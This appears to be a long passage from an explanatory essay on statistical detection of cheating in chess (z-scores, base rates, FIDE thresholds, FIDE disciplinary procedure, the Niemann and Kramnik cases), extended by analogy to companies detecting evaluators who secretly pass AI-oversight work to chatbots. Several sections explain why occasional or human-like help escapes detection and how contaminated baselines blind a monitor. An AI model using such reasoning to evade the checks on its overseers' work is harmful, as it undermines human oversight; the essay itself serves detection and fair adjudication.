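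A threshold of 4.25 would be too low for in-person chess. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds that a flagged player cheated would be only about 10 to 1, by Regan's rounded figures. The threshold would also flag about one innocent player a year, and he regards punishing that player as a serious human-rights error that FIDE could not accept every year. At 5.00, the odds are about 350 to 1, and he expects an innocent player to cross the threshold once in 20 to 30 years.

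For online play, FIDE uses a threshold of 4.25. Its regulations give odds of about 1,000 to 1 that a player flagged at that threshold cheated, which corresponds to a base rate of roughly 1%. A flagged online player is therefore more likely to be guilty than a flagged in-person player, even though the threshold is lower. But an honest player is also about 37 times as likely to cross 4.25 as 5.00, and online players play far more games. In 2020, when people were playing 75 million games a month on the website Lichess alone, Regan considered even 5.00 inadequate on its own for that volume. Websites have to either wrongly penalize more honest players or let more cheats through, and he reports discussions about making online penalties less permanent so that more mistakes would be tolerable.

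The threshold falls to 2.50 when the score only supports other evidence. An honest player reaches 2.50 about once in 161 attempts, so the score is weak evidence by itself. But suppose arbiters catch a player looking at a phone during a game, and half of all players caught this way are cheating. A score of 2.50 could then raise the odds that the player is cheating from even to as much as 161 to 1.

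The other evidence has to be something that cheats do more often than honest players. Regan considers a player with a z-score of 4.265 who wore an unusually bulky sweater on a hot day and was searched, but nothing was found. He supposes that 1 player in 100, or about 1,000 a year, wears or does something comparably odd. An honest player with both such a score and such an oddity would then appear only once in 100 years, and he argues that this raises the odds of cheating from 10:1 to about 1,000:1.

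He also imagines a defence lawyer replying that nobody knows whether players in bulky sweaters cheat more than others. The lawyer has the better argument. If they cheat at the usual rate of 1 in 10,000, those 1,000 players include a cheat only once in ten years. Guilty and innocent coincidences are both 100 times rarer, so the odds are still 10 to 1. A reader named Peter Gerdes objected in the comments that officials who have already seen a high score may go looking for a sweater.

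Better evidence is available online, where platforms can record mouse clicks, the timing of moves and whether the player switched to another window. If these records produce a z-score of their own, z₂, and it is independent of the score from the moves, z₁, Regan combines the two with equal weight:

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

Two scores of 3.5 give a combined score of 4.95, which an honest player would reach about once in 2.7 million attempts. This calculation assumes that the two scores are independent. If both were high for the same innocent reason, such as an outdated rating, combining them would add much less evidence than the formula implies.

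### Picking out a streak

Kramnik, the accused in 2006, became an accuser in November 2023. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, had scored 45.5 points in 46 online games with three minutes per player, and Kramnik insinuated that he might have cheated because such a run was so improbable. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, identify this as the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. (In 2026, FIDE banned Kramnik over public statements about several players, without ruling on his statistical methods.)

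The run was less improbable than it sounds. Nakamura's rating was about 366 points above his opponents' average, which gives him an 89.16% chance of winning each game. The chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is

46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 ≈ 0.029

Maharaj and colleagues then assume that a cheat would certainly produce such a run. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, which they take from the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, the probability that Nakamura was innocent is 99.65%. With 1 in 500, it is 93.5%. Their plot extends to a base rate of about 1 in 100, where their formula gives about 74%. At 1 in 50, the top of Regan's usual online range, it gives only about 58%. They argue that elite players have too much reputation to lose for cheating to be common among them. That is plausible, but it means their confident answer comes mostly from the base rate and very little from the games.

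Nakamura's own defence was that he had played more than 3,500 games on the site and Kramnik had picked out 46 of them. Maharaj and colleagues reject this defence too, citing the likelihood principle, under which the rule for when to stop collecting data should not affect the conclusions drawn from them. But choosing a streak after seeing the results is different from deciding when to stop. A record of 3,500 games contains 76 separate blocks of 46. If each block has a 2.9% chance of containing 45 wins, an honest player has about an 89% chance of producing at least one such block. This figure is rough because the opponents may have been stronger in other blocks, but Nakamura's defence was a good one.

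An organisation can make a similar mistake by testing the same person repeatedly. If a test flags 1% of honest players and officials apply it to 60 separate batches of one player's games, an honest player has a 45% chance of being flagged at least once. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose keeping a running total that starts at 1. After each game, officials multiply the total by a number that depends on how unusual the game was, chosen so that its average for honest players is no more than 1. A game in the middle of the honest range multiplies the total by 0.64, while a one-in-a-thousand game multiplies it by 17.75. Officials flag the player if the total ever reaches 100. An honest player has at most a 1% chance of being flagged, however long the monitoring lasts.

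In simulated matches of up to 60 games, this method flagged none of 400 honest players and 98% of players with blatant help, typically after 14 games. It flagged only 2.5% of players with mild help, and Turk and Polson warn against treating an unflagged record as evidence of innocence. The 1% limit on false flags applies to each person separately. An organisation that monitored 10,000 honest people could flag as many as 100 of them, so its threshold for flagging someone would need to be much higher than 100.

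### A pool of 10,000 evaluators

In this invented example, a company has 10,000 evaluators and a test for secret AI use that gives z-scores. Honest evaluators' scores follow the standard bell curve, which the company could only know by testing people who had certainly worked without AI. Secret users' scores have the same spread but average 2.5, so half of them score at least 2.5 and about 7% score at least 4. The base rate of secret use is 1%, which means 100 secret users and 9,900 honest evaluators. The table compares results at this base rate with results at 30%.

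| Base rate | Threshold | AI users flagged | Honest evaluators flagged | Share of flags that are correct | AI users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 50 | 61 | 45% | 50 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 7 | 0.3 | 96% | 93 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1,500 | 43 | 97% | 1,500 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 200 | 0.2 | 99.9% | 2,800 |

If the base rate of cheating is 1% and the threshold is 2.5, most of the people the company accuses are honest. If the base rate is 30%, accusations at the same threshold are correct 97% of the time. A manager can't tell from an evaluator's score alone which situation applies.

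A higher base rate of cheating makes an accusation more likely to be right, but it also makes a clean result less reassuring. If 1% of evaluators secretly use AI, only about one in 200 of those below 2.5 is doing so. If 30% do, the figure is more than one in six. At that rate, the company could dismiss everyone it had flagged and still have 1,500 evaluators forwarding their work to a chatbot.

Repeating the test makes the many-players problem worse. If the company ran it every month on fresh work, a threshold of 2.5 would produce over 700 false flags a year at the 1% base rate, though some people would be flagged more than once. A threshold of 4 would produce about four false flags a year, but it would miss 93% of secret users each time.

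Nobody knows the base rate of secret AI use for most kinds of overseer, and the few estimates cover particular groups. A company can still work out how high the base rate would have to be for an accusation to be safe. With this invented test, a threshold of 2.5 gives 99% confidence only if at least 55% of evaluators secretly use AI, while a threshold of 4 requires only about 4.5%. If the company has no good reason to believe that the true rate is above the minimum for its threshold, it needs other evidence before it accuses anyone.

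The whole group's scores can help estimate the rate of cheating. In a comment on his 2020 post, Regan describes an online field of 1,000 players in which a couple of dozen had z-scores between 3 and 4. Honest play would produce only one or two such scores, so he is confident that more than half of those high scorers cheated, although he could not safely accuse any one of them. A company could look for a similar excess of high scores among its evaluators.

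That estimate would be very sensitive to bad calibration. Among 10,000 honest evaluators, about 13 should score above 3. If the company has slightly underestimated everyone's ability, so that every score is half a standard deviation too high, about 62 will. The company would then infer that it had nearly 50 secret AI users when it had none.

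## Why light or human-like help escapes the statistics

In the invented pool of 10,000 evaluators, the people who secretly used AI had an average z-score of 2.5. In a real test, that average could be much higher or much lower, depending on how often people take help, how far the help differs from what they would have done alone, and whether the work the tester uses as the unaided standard was really done without help.

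### Help on a few moves

Suppose a player matches the engine's first choice on half of all moves without help and on every move with it. If the player takes help on a share f of n moves, the expected number of matches is

½(1 − f)n + fn = n/2 + fn/2

An honest player expects n/2 matches, with a standard deviation of √(n × ½ × ½) = √n/2. Dividing the excess, fn/2, by that standard deviation gives a rule of thumb:

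z = f√n

To expect a score of 5, FIDE's threshold when the moves are the only evidence, an investigator needs (5/f)² moves.

| Share of moves with help | Moves needed to expect z = 5 | Games, at 40 moves each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | less than 1 |
| One in ten | 2,500 | about 63 |
| One in forty | 40,000 | 1,000 |

These figures understate the number of moves needed. With an expected score of 5, about half of such players will score lower, and catching 95% of them takes roughly 1.8 times as many moves. Regan's correction for linked moves, which divides the match score by 1.15, raises the number of moves by another third.

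Strong players are harder to catch because they match the engine more often anyway. If the unaided match rate is p instead of one half, the rule becomes

z = f√n · √((1 − p)/p)

At a rating of 2800, where Regan expects a match rate of 61%, the investigator needs about 56% more moves than the table shows. Regan's test of lost value may need fewer, since it also reflects how bad a mistake the help prevented. But any score that adds up evidence move by move grows with f√n, where f is the share of helped moves and n is the number of moves examined, so cutting f to a tenth always requires about a hundred times as many moves.

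This matters because a few strong moves can change the result of a game. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) played the engine Stockfish against itself, with both sides weakened to an Elo rating of 1500. In some games, White received a limited number of moves from Stockfish at its full strength of 3190. Over a million games per condition, White averaged 0.51 points per game without help, 0.71 with one well-timed strong move and 0.82 with two. By the Elo formula, those gains correspond to about 140 and 255 rating points. Five strong moves at random points raised the average only to 0.585.

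No humans took part in these games. To estimate what the help would be worth to a person, Keren compared the weakened engine's scores from equally good positions with those of human players rated about 1500. The humans wasted more of their advantages and scored about 0.08 points per game less on average. Subtracting that gives an average score of 0.63 per game with one helped move. The correction is rough, but a score of 0.63 is still worth more than 80 rating points, and by the rule of thumb, move-matching would take a thousand games to expose the help.

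The player's results would reveal the help sooner. In Keren's simulation, one strong move added 0.19 points per game, and the standard deviation of a single result is at most half a point, so the surplus over the expected score would reach z = 5 within about 175 games. That calculation holds only while the player's rating stays the same, and winning raises it.

Turk and Polson also simulated a player who takes help on a fixed number of moves in each 40-move game. Over 40 games, their running total had almost no chance of flagging a player who took help on five or fewer moves per game. The chance was 15% at eight moves, 79% at twelve and nearly 100% at twenty. They present this as a limit on any method that relies on move quality. That seems too strong, because their monitor mainly detects accuracy that rises just after positions become difficult. It uses a running count of matches as one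 input but doesn't test whether that count is higher than expected. By the rule of thumb, five helped moves per game would give a match count an expected z-score of 5 over the same 1,600 moves, if the estimate of the unaided match rate were exactly right.

### Help that resembles human choices

The rule of thumb depends on help coming from an engine whose choices an investigator can look up. But researchers have also built programs designed to play the move a person would play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced one of the first, Maia, a set of neural networks each trained on the games of people within a narrow band of ratings. Training rewards each network for giving a high probability to the move the person chose, whether or not it was good. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network trained on players rated 1900 was tested on players rated 1100. No ordinary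 engine in the comparison did better than that at any level.

A position has more than 30 legal moves on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), so these predictions are far better than chance. The study also found that Maia shares most of the human biases examined, such as a preference for captures and checks, but not the reluctance to move pieces backwards.

Later models predict human moves better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which takes into account both players' ratings and the last few positions. On 884,049 positions from fast online games, it predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for its predecessor, Maia-2. In *Otter* (2026), Tarun Kumar S added the time left on the clock and the last 20 moves. In slower online games, Otter's first guess was right 55.2% of the time, and its top five guesses included the person's move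 91% of the time. Allie, the subject of *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also imitates how long people think before they move, so a website that uses move timing as separate evidence can't assume that a program's timing will look mechanical.

Investigators could use such models too. Their input includes the layout of the board, which Regan's model does not use. Better predictions would reduce the uncertainty about how an honest player would behave, making real departures easier to see.

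People find human-like machine play hard to recognise. In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 12 chess players rated 1700 or higher judged whether their opponent was human. The opponent was a language model connected to the internal workings of a chess engine. The players identified it as a machine in only 39% of trials, which is worse than guessing. They identified a version that received the engine's analysis as text 72% of the time. The result is weak evidence of what an investigator could detect, because the group was small and an impression formed during a game is much weaker than a statistical test on hundreds of games.

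On Regan's figures, the expected match rate rises so slowly with rating that help resembling a human 400 rating points stronger would raise a player's match rate by only about six percentage points, even if the player took it on every move. Reaching z = 5 would then take about 1,600 moves, compared with 25 for someone who copies the engine.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, set out the general limit behind this. They were writing about text, but the mathematics applies to any two sources, including a person and a program that choose chess moves. The total variation distance, TV, measures how different the sources are. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that each produces output x, then

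TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV is 0 if the sources behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same output. For any test, the rate of false alarms and the rate of misses add up to at least 1 − TV. If half the samples come from each source, the best possible accuracy is therefore

(1 + TV)/2

In the three-move position from the section on Regan's model, a player rated 1600 chooses the moves with probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, and an engine always plays the first. The TV between them is ½(0.40 + 0.32 + 0.08) = 0.40, so the best possible test on a single move is right 70% of the time. A player rated 2700 chooses the moves with probabilities of about 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. The TV between the two humans is only 0.08, so the best possible accuracy falls to 54%, slightly better than guessing.

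Sadasivan and colleagues argued that reliable detection becomes impossible as the TV between human and machine text approaches zero. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a tester can collect more samples. A single flip is almost useless for telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, but after 62,500 flips the biased coin's expected number of heads is five standard deviations above the fair coin's. If both coins are fair, more flips add nothing, because any sequence is as likely from one coin as from the other.

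The number of samples needed to tell two sources apart grows roughly with 1/TV² when they produce the same outputs at slightly different rates. (Detection takes far fewer samples if one source produces an output that no honest person would, such as a phrase planted through a hidden marker.) The rule of thumb for occasional help follows from this. If a player gets help on a fraction f of moves, the TV between that player and an honest one is f times the TV between the source of help and the honest player, so the required sample grows with 1/f².

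This is somewhat less worrying in chess, because help that leaves a player's moves unchanged gives no advantage in the game, so a cheat has to create some difference to benefit. But an evaluator who forwards work to a chatbot saves hours even if the verdicts are no better, and may be satisfied if they don't change at all.

### A record that already includes the help

Regan's model compares a player with others who have the same rating. But if the player has had help since the first rated game, the rating already reflects that help.

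If a player whose unaided strength is 1500 gets one strong move per game, worth the 140 rating points that Keren's simulation implies, the player's rating will climb to about 1640 and stop there, because at that rating the formula predicts the player's actual results. After that, both the results and the moves look normal. An honest player rated 1640 matches the engine about 2.2 percentage points more often than one rated 1500, according to Regan's figures. One helped move in forty can add at most 2.5 percentage points, only about 0.3 more than the higher rating already explains, so there is almost nothing left to detect.

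Heavy engine use would still stand out, because Regan's model takes its settings from other people, and even the strongest of them fall far short of a 100% match rate with the engine. An investigator who relied only on the player's own past games would miss it if those games were also full of engine moves, because the new games would look the same. Turk and Polson, whose method learns what is normal from a player's earlier games, stress that those games must reflect honest play.

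Models of individual playing style offer a partial answer by estimating whether the same person chose the moves in two sets of games. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a neural network to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers, so that games by the same player have similar lists. They then gave it 100 unlabelled games by one player and 100 labelled games by each of 2,844 candidates. The network picked the right player 86% of the time when the first 15 moves of every game were left out, and 98% of the time when they were included.

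The method was much less reliable for top players, finding the right one among 2,157 highly ranked candidates only 31% of the time. An honest change of habit can also mislead it. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues split a player's games as White by first move, the two halves were on average as far apart as games by different people.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, compared the distribution of moves by 16 leading players of the last century and found that each had a consistent style. On a scale from 0 to 1, two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while sets by different players differed by at least 0.101. Some of that gap may come from when they played, since the popular openings changed over the century.

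A person's mistakes seem to be especially distinctive. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) reports that separate models of 400 players could identify the right player 98.3% of the time from 100 games, and 98.9% of the time from blunders alone. Programs that imitate people in general are poor at reproducing mistakes. Tarun Kumar S found that Otter predicts too few blunders, because it favours the most common move at each level and any particular blunder is rare. This may change, since *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a method that adapts a general model to one person from as few as 20 games, although it was only about two percentage points more accurate than the original Maia.

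Playing style can identify a person but doesn't measure their skill. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues restricted the task to players rated close to 1900, their network still identified the right player 92.6% of the time, so it must have been using something other than strength. A match in style shows only that the same source probably produced both sets of games, and that source could be a player with an engine. The comparison is useful if the investigator knows that one of the sets is the player's own work. Someone who began grading AI answers after chatbots became common may never have produced a set of grades without AI help.

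### Two hundred judgements

Suppose that the physician from the opening example submits 200 yes-or-no verdicts. As in the earlier calculation, the physician and a chatbot are each right 90% of the time and agree on 82% of answers without any copying. The company knows which chatbot the physician might be using and can reproduce its verdicts. With 0.82 in place of one half, the expected score for a physician who takes a share f of the verdicts from the chatbot is

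z = f√200 · √(0.18/0.82) ≈ 6.6f

The company can use this formula only if it knows the 82% figure, which it would have to measure among people known to have worked alone. If it used the average of its whole workforce instead, and 30% of its evaluators forwarded everything, it would set the normal rate of agreement at 87.4%. The last column of the table shows the effect.

| Verdicts taken from the chatbot | Expected z, correct standard of 82% | Expected z, contaminated standard of 87.4% |
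|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2.3 |
| 20 of 200 | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| 100 of 200 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| All 200 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Even with the correct standard, the physician would have to forward about 150 of the 200 verdicts to have a 50% chance of reaching a z-score of 5. With the contaminated standard, someone who forwarded half of them would look only slightly unusual.

The company may also compare the verdicts with the wrong chatbot. If the physician used a different, equally accurate chatbot, and the two chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the chatbots agree on 86.5% of answers. A physician who forwarded all 200 verdicts would then have an expected z-score of 1.7. An honest physician whose errors had the same correlation with the company's chatbot would have the same expected score, so counting more agreements could not distinguish the two physicians.

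Collecting more work helps only if the standard is very accurate. The company would need about 11,400 verdicts to expect a z-score of 5 from someone who forwards one verdict in ten. With that many verdicts, if the standard were 82% but the true rate of honest agreement were 83%, an evaluator who had never used a chatbot would have an expected score of 2.8.

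## How chess authorities decide a case

Chess authorities must decide whether a high z-score proves cheating, and the accused player usually denies it. FIDE decides under published rules that set out who must prove what. Websites such as Chess.com can close a player's account under their own terms of service.

### From complaint to judgement

The current edition of FIDE's Fair Play Regulations has applied since 18 November 2024, and FIDE's ethics commission still relied on it in July 2026. Anyone with a FIDE identity number may complain, but they must do so in writing on a set form and give all the reasons they have at the time. During a tournament, the complaint goes to the chief fair play officer or the chief arbiter, who must warn the complainant about the penalty for an unfounded complaint. Anyone who complains after the tournament must explain the delay. FIDE's Fair Play Commission can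 also open a case itself, based on any information it receives.

The commission can then appoint an investigatory panel of up to three of its members. The panel considers physical evidence, eyewitness accounts and statistics, and may ask a grandmaster for an opinion. If all the members agree that the player did not cheat, or that the evidence is too weak, they dismiss the complaint. If even one member disagrees, the panel writes a report with a proposed sanction, and the full commission decides by majority vote whether to send the case on.

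Three members of the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission, which FIDE describes as independent of its president and elected bodies, decide the case. Either side can appeal to the commission's Appeal Chamber. The 2021 draft of FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Code, which took effect in revised form in 2022, then allows only the accused one further appeal, to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. Under the draft, a ban normally lasts between one month and 15 years, and the commission can also take away titles and prizes.

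### Burden and standard of proof

In an ordinary case, FIDE has to prove that the player cheated. The commission must be comfortably satisfied that it has done so, "bearing in mind the seriousness of the allegation". This standard lies between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. That makes some sense, because a sports tribunal can end a career but can't imprison anyone, and it has no police powers to search for evidence.

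FIDE translates comfortable satisfaction into 99% to 99.9% confidence, which is strict for a standard that is supposed to be lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a chamber convicted 1,000 players at exactly 99% confidence, it would expect ten of them to be innocent. The percentages are useful only for statistical evidence, because a chamber with a phone, a witness and a player's changing story cannot calculate a figure and must judge whether it is satisfied.

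### When the burden moves to the player

A z-score above FIDE's threshold creates a presumption of cheating, but the burden of proof shifts to the player only if the Fair Play Commission starts proceedings. The player must then show that innocence is more likely than guilt, which is a lower standard than FIDE must meet in an ordinary case. Under the draft code, a player who fails can receive the full penalty even if no other evidence supports the statistics. Under the regulations, these cases also go through a fast-track procedure.

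The idea goes back at least to FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2020), a proposal to its congress that would have applied the threshold now used for online games to all chess.

The current regulations do not list what would count as a rebuttal. A player's best defense is probably to challenge the calculation. Suppose a teenager whose rating is 300 points too low scores 5.1 over 300 moves played in person. On Regan's figures, an honest player this underrated would make about 13 or 14 more matches than the model predicts. After a correction for linked moves, those extra matches add about 1.4 to the match score. If correcting the rating lowered the combined score by the same amount, to 3.7, the odds of cheating would be about even at Regan's base rate of 1 in 10,000.

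Regan already adds an allowance for young players' improvement, so the teenager would have to show that the allowance was too small. Another player might show that the analyst had counted moves prepared at home as decisions made during the game. A third might ask for a test with a different engine, since the choice of engine can change the score considerably.

Proving directly that one had no help is much harder. Suppose an in-person player is at the threshold, where Regan puts the odds of cheating at about 350 to 1, and shows that officials' scans before every game found nothing. If the scans would catch 95% of players with a hidden device and never flag an honest one, a clean record is 20 times as likely for an honest player as for one with a device. The odds of cheating fall to 17.5 to 1, so the player still loses despite this good evidence. Online, where FIDE gives odds of 1,000 to 1,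 the player would need evidence more than 1,000 times as likely if they were innocent as if they had cheated. Few people have such evidence, because a camera shows only part of a room and a witness can vouch only for what they saw.

The player could also offer to play again under close supervision. A strong performance would show that the player has the skill, which would make the first result less surprising, but it would not show that they played without help the first time. A weak performance might only reflect nerves or the small number of games.

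FIDE still has good reasons for the presumption. A hidden earpiece, or a friend who signals moves from the audience, may leave no trace except the moves. If FIDE always had to produce the device, it could not punish a careful cheat, however improbable the moves. A published threshold also stops officials from applying a lower one to an unpopular player. Anti-doping rules similarly shift the burden by requiring an athlete whose sample contains a banned substance to explain how it got there.

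The comparison with doping is imperfect because a laboratory finds the substance itself and can usually test a second sample, whereas a z-score shows only that an honest player would rarely have chosen such moves. The odds that a player cheated also depend on the base rate of cheating, and the presumption makes the player bear the risk that Regan's estimate is wrong. If only one in-person player in 100,000 cheats, the odds at the threshold are about 35 to 1, or 97% confidence, which is below FIDE's minimum.

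The rule also covers "a single game, or a series of games or tournaments", so officials could test several sets of a player's games and act on the highest score. A player who raises these objections has to pay their own costs, as each side does, and argue against the only method that FIDE has approved.

FIDE doesn't need to shift the burden of proof if the statistics already prove guilt under the ordinary standard. Defenders of the presumption can argue that odds of 350 to 1 meet that standard, so the presumption changes little. But when the statistics fall short, shifting the burden leads FIDE to convict players it would otherwise have cleared. FIDE could keep the threshold as a reason to prosecute and still bear the burden itself.

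### Evidence other than the moves

In online chess, FIDE can also find that a player cheated when the statistics fall short of the threshold. The regulations allow it to rely on video, the opinions of chess experts and other circumstances. For instance, a webcam might show a player looking at the same spot off-screen before every difficult move. Without the threshold score, there is no presumption of cheating, so FIDE has to prove the cheating to the ordinary standard, though it may use a z-score below the threshold as supporting evidence.

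If a grandmaster reviewing a player's games knows that officials suspect the player, the grandmaster may be too quick to attribute moves to an engine, and the opinion then adds little to the original suspicion. The opinion would be stronger evidence if the grandmaster received the games without names, mixed with games by players whom nobody suspects.

FIDE also punishes some conduct without proving that anyone had help. A player who brings a phone into the playing hall or refuses a scan commits an offence whether or not they cheated. In a supervised online event, officials can penalise a player who turns off the camera or stops sharing the screen, but under the regulations this alone does not lead to an assumption of cheating. Officials can therefore penalise what they observe and keep the accusation of cheating for cases with more evidence.

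Physical evidence can also lead to severe penalties. FIDE's Appeal Chamber ruled in *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025) on Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster accused of using a phone at that event. FIDE banned him for three years from October 2024, with the last year suspended, and revoked his grandmaster title.

### Protecting the accused

FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating. Regan's test also checks whether players do better than their ratings predict, but it includes an estimate of how often an honest player would do that well. A complainant who has only lost to a lower-rated opponent has no such estimate, and upsets are normal in chess.

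Everyone involved must keep a complaint confidential until the investigation ends, and the Fair Play Commission can refer anyone who breaks this rule to the ethics commission. Unless the panel unanimously dismisses a case, it must tell the accused about it in writing and let them submit statements and documents. The accused can get help from a lawyer or someone else.

The rules also protect players from reckless accusations, even private ones. An accuser needs "acceptable grounds" for a reasonable suspicion. However, a player may always report a suspicion privately to an arbiter during a tournament so that officials can watch the suspect. Without that exception, players might keep quiet about odd behavior for fear of punishment.

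The Fair Play Commission can issue a warning for a manifestly unfounded complaint. It can send severe or repeated cases to the ethics commission, and posting an accusation on social media can make a case severe. The 2020 proposal had a fixed scale for public accusations, with suspensions of up to three months for a first offence and six months for later ones. The current regulations contain no such scale, and the ethics commission has since imposed a much longer ban.

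### The Niemann affair

On 4 September 2022, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day without explanation, and many people took this as an accusation of cheating. Niemann then admitted cheating online at 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person. Later that month, Carlsen wrote that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

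Regan analysed Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found his results normal. That is good evidence against regular engine use, but much weaker evidence against a single signal at a critical moment. However, nobody produced evidence of such a signal.

In its *Hans Niemann Report* (2022), Chess.com concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money and the most recent in 2020. Besides the moves, the site had records of when he switched to another window, evidence that no arbiter at an in-person tournament could have. It considered his rise in in-person chess unusually fast, but wrote that it had no direct evidence that he had cheated in person, against Carlsen or anyone else.

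Someone who has cheated online may be more likely than average to cheat at the board. Suppose a history of online cheating raises the odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A z-score of 5 would then be almost conclusive evidence of cheating. But a normal score would add nothing to the suspicion, and the player would still be about 99% likely to be innocent.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million in October 2022. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com allowed Niemann to return, and Carlsen acknowledged there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game. In December 2023, FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

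### The ban on Kramnik

From 2023, Kramnik published statistics about named players in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly tournament, which he sometimes called "Cheating Tuesdays". His targets included Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular chess teacher, and the Czech grandmaster David Navara. FIDE's Management Board filed a complaint against Kramnik in November 2025, and the Fair Play Commission filed another in December. The ethics commission ruled on both complaints in FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* (2026), dated 3 July.

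Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. According to ChessBase's *Kramnik files lawsuit against FIDE*, he spoke in his final stream about the severe strain of Kramnik's allegations and was found dead the next day. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death as context and said expressly that it was not claiming Kramnik had caused it. Kramnik denied any connection, and the ethics commission made no finding on the cause of death.

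Navara told FIDE that the accusations had led to panic attacks, a rapid fall of 68 rating points and suicidal thoughts in June 2024. Kramnik denied accusing Navara of cheating and said Navara had misunderstood one of his posts.

The Fair Play Commission asked several experts to examine Kramnik's statistics. David Smerdon, a grandmaster, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their winning streaks were consistent with chance. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Nakamura or Naroditsky. Kramnik objected that the experts had misrepresented his method, which looked for "overperforming streaks", not just winning ones.

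The ethics commission could not settle that dispute. Kramnik had not fully disclosed his method, and he had refused to answer the investigatory panel's questions because he denied its jurisdiction. The experts had only fragments to work from, so the three-member chamber held that they had not definitively proved the method unreliable. It added that even a reliable method would not excuse misconduct in using it.

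The chamber upheld eight of the eleven charges. All three members found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying and of failing in his duty as a role model. By majorities of two to one, they also found that he had failed to respect other players' dignity, harassed them, subjected them to psychological abuse, made unjustified accusations, made reckless accusations of cheating and failed to cooperate with the investigation.

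They dismissed the other three charges, also by two to one. The majority found no breach of the duty of integrity and honesty, noting that Kramnik had offered to work with FIDE against cheating. It rejected the responsibility and accountability charge for much the same reasons. It dismissed the charge of causing reputational harm because his posts had not discredited FIDE's events and any injured players would have to bring their own claims.

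The chair, Khaled Arfa, would have upheld only three of the eight charges. He argued that publishing statistics about a player is not in itself an accusation, and cited a 2023 ruling on whether withdrawing from a tournament is one. The majority considered how a reasonable reader would understand the posts, and concluded that someone who repeatedly links named players to suspicious results and invites readers to draw their own conclusions can be making an accusation without stating it outright. The majority is more convincing on this point, because otherwise an accuser could avoid responsibility by phrasing the charge as a question.

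Arfa made a better argument about the method, asking how the majority could treat it as inadequate grounds for suspicion if the experts could not refute it. He also pointed out that other leading players had expressed doubts about Titled Tuesday or about Naroditsky. The majority's answer depends on the accuser having to justify the accusation. FIDE only had to show that Kramnik lacked adequate grounds for naming people in public, not that his method was wrong. A method that nobody else can check doesn't provide those grounds, and other players' suspicions may have no better basis. The majority accepted that his analysis might have justified a private inquiry.

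The chamber also rejected some of the evidence against Kramnik. The Management Board had supported many of its allegations with links to web pages, but FIDE's rules require copies in the file. The chamber explained that a page can change or disappear before an appeal, so a link may not preserve what a person wrote.

The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. The chamber held that it could not combine two main penalties for the same breach. It banned Kramnik for two years from playing in FIDE competitions and from working in chess as an official or coach, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community. It suspended the second year of the ban, which he will serve only if he commits another breach within a three-year probation period.

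Kramnik appealed, first within FIDE and then to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The court scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). No outcome had been reported by 5 December. In September, Kramnik had also announced a suit against FIDE in a Lausanne court for about $675,000 in damages.

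### What a website can do

FIDE's fair play rules cover online games only in its own official competitions, although FIDE may monitor private events with prize money or top players. Chess.com players accept its terms when they open an account, and the company can close the account if it decides they have cheated. Chess.com does not have to use FIDE's thresholds, convene a panel or offer an appeal to an outside court.

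A website can therefore act much faster. Chess.com suspended Kramnik's blog in 2023 over his accusations and, by his account, restored it a month later. FIDE did not rule on posts from that year until July 2026, eight months after the first formal complaint. Speed matters to a company that handles millions of games, and wrongly closing an account usually does less damage than a mistaken FIDE ban, because the player can still compete elsewhere.

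That is true only while the closure stays private. Chess.com excluded Niemann from its own championship and then published a long report about him, which affected his reputation far beyond the website. In the Kramnik decision, the ethics chamber wrote that nobody responsible for the other detection systems used them to publish data about named individuals, but Chess.com clearly did so in its report on Niemann.

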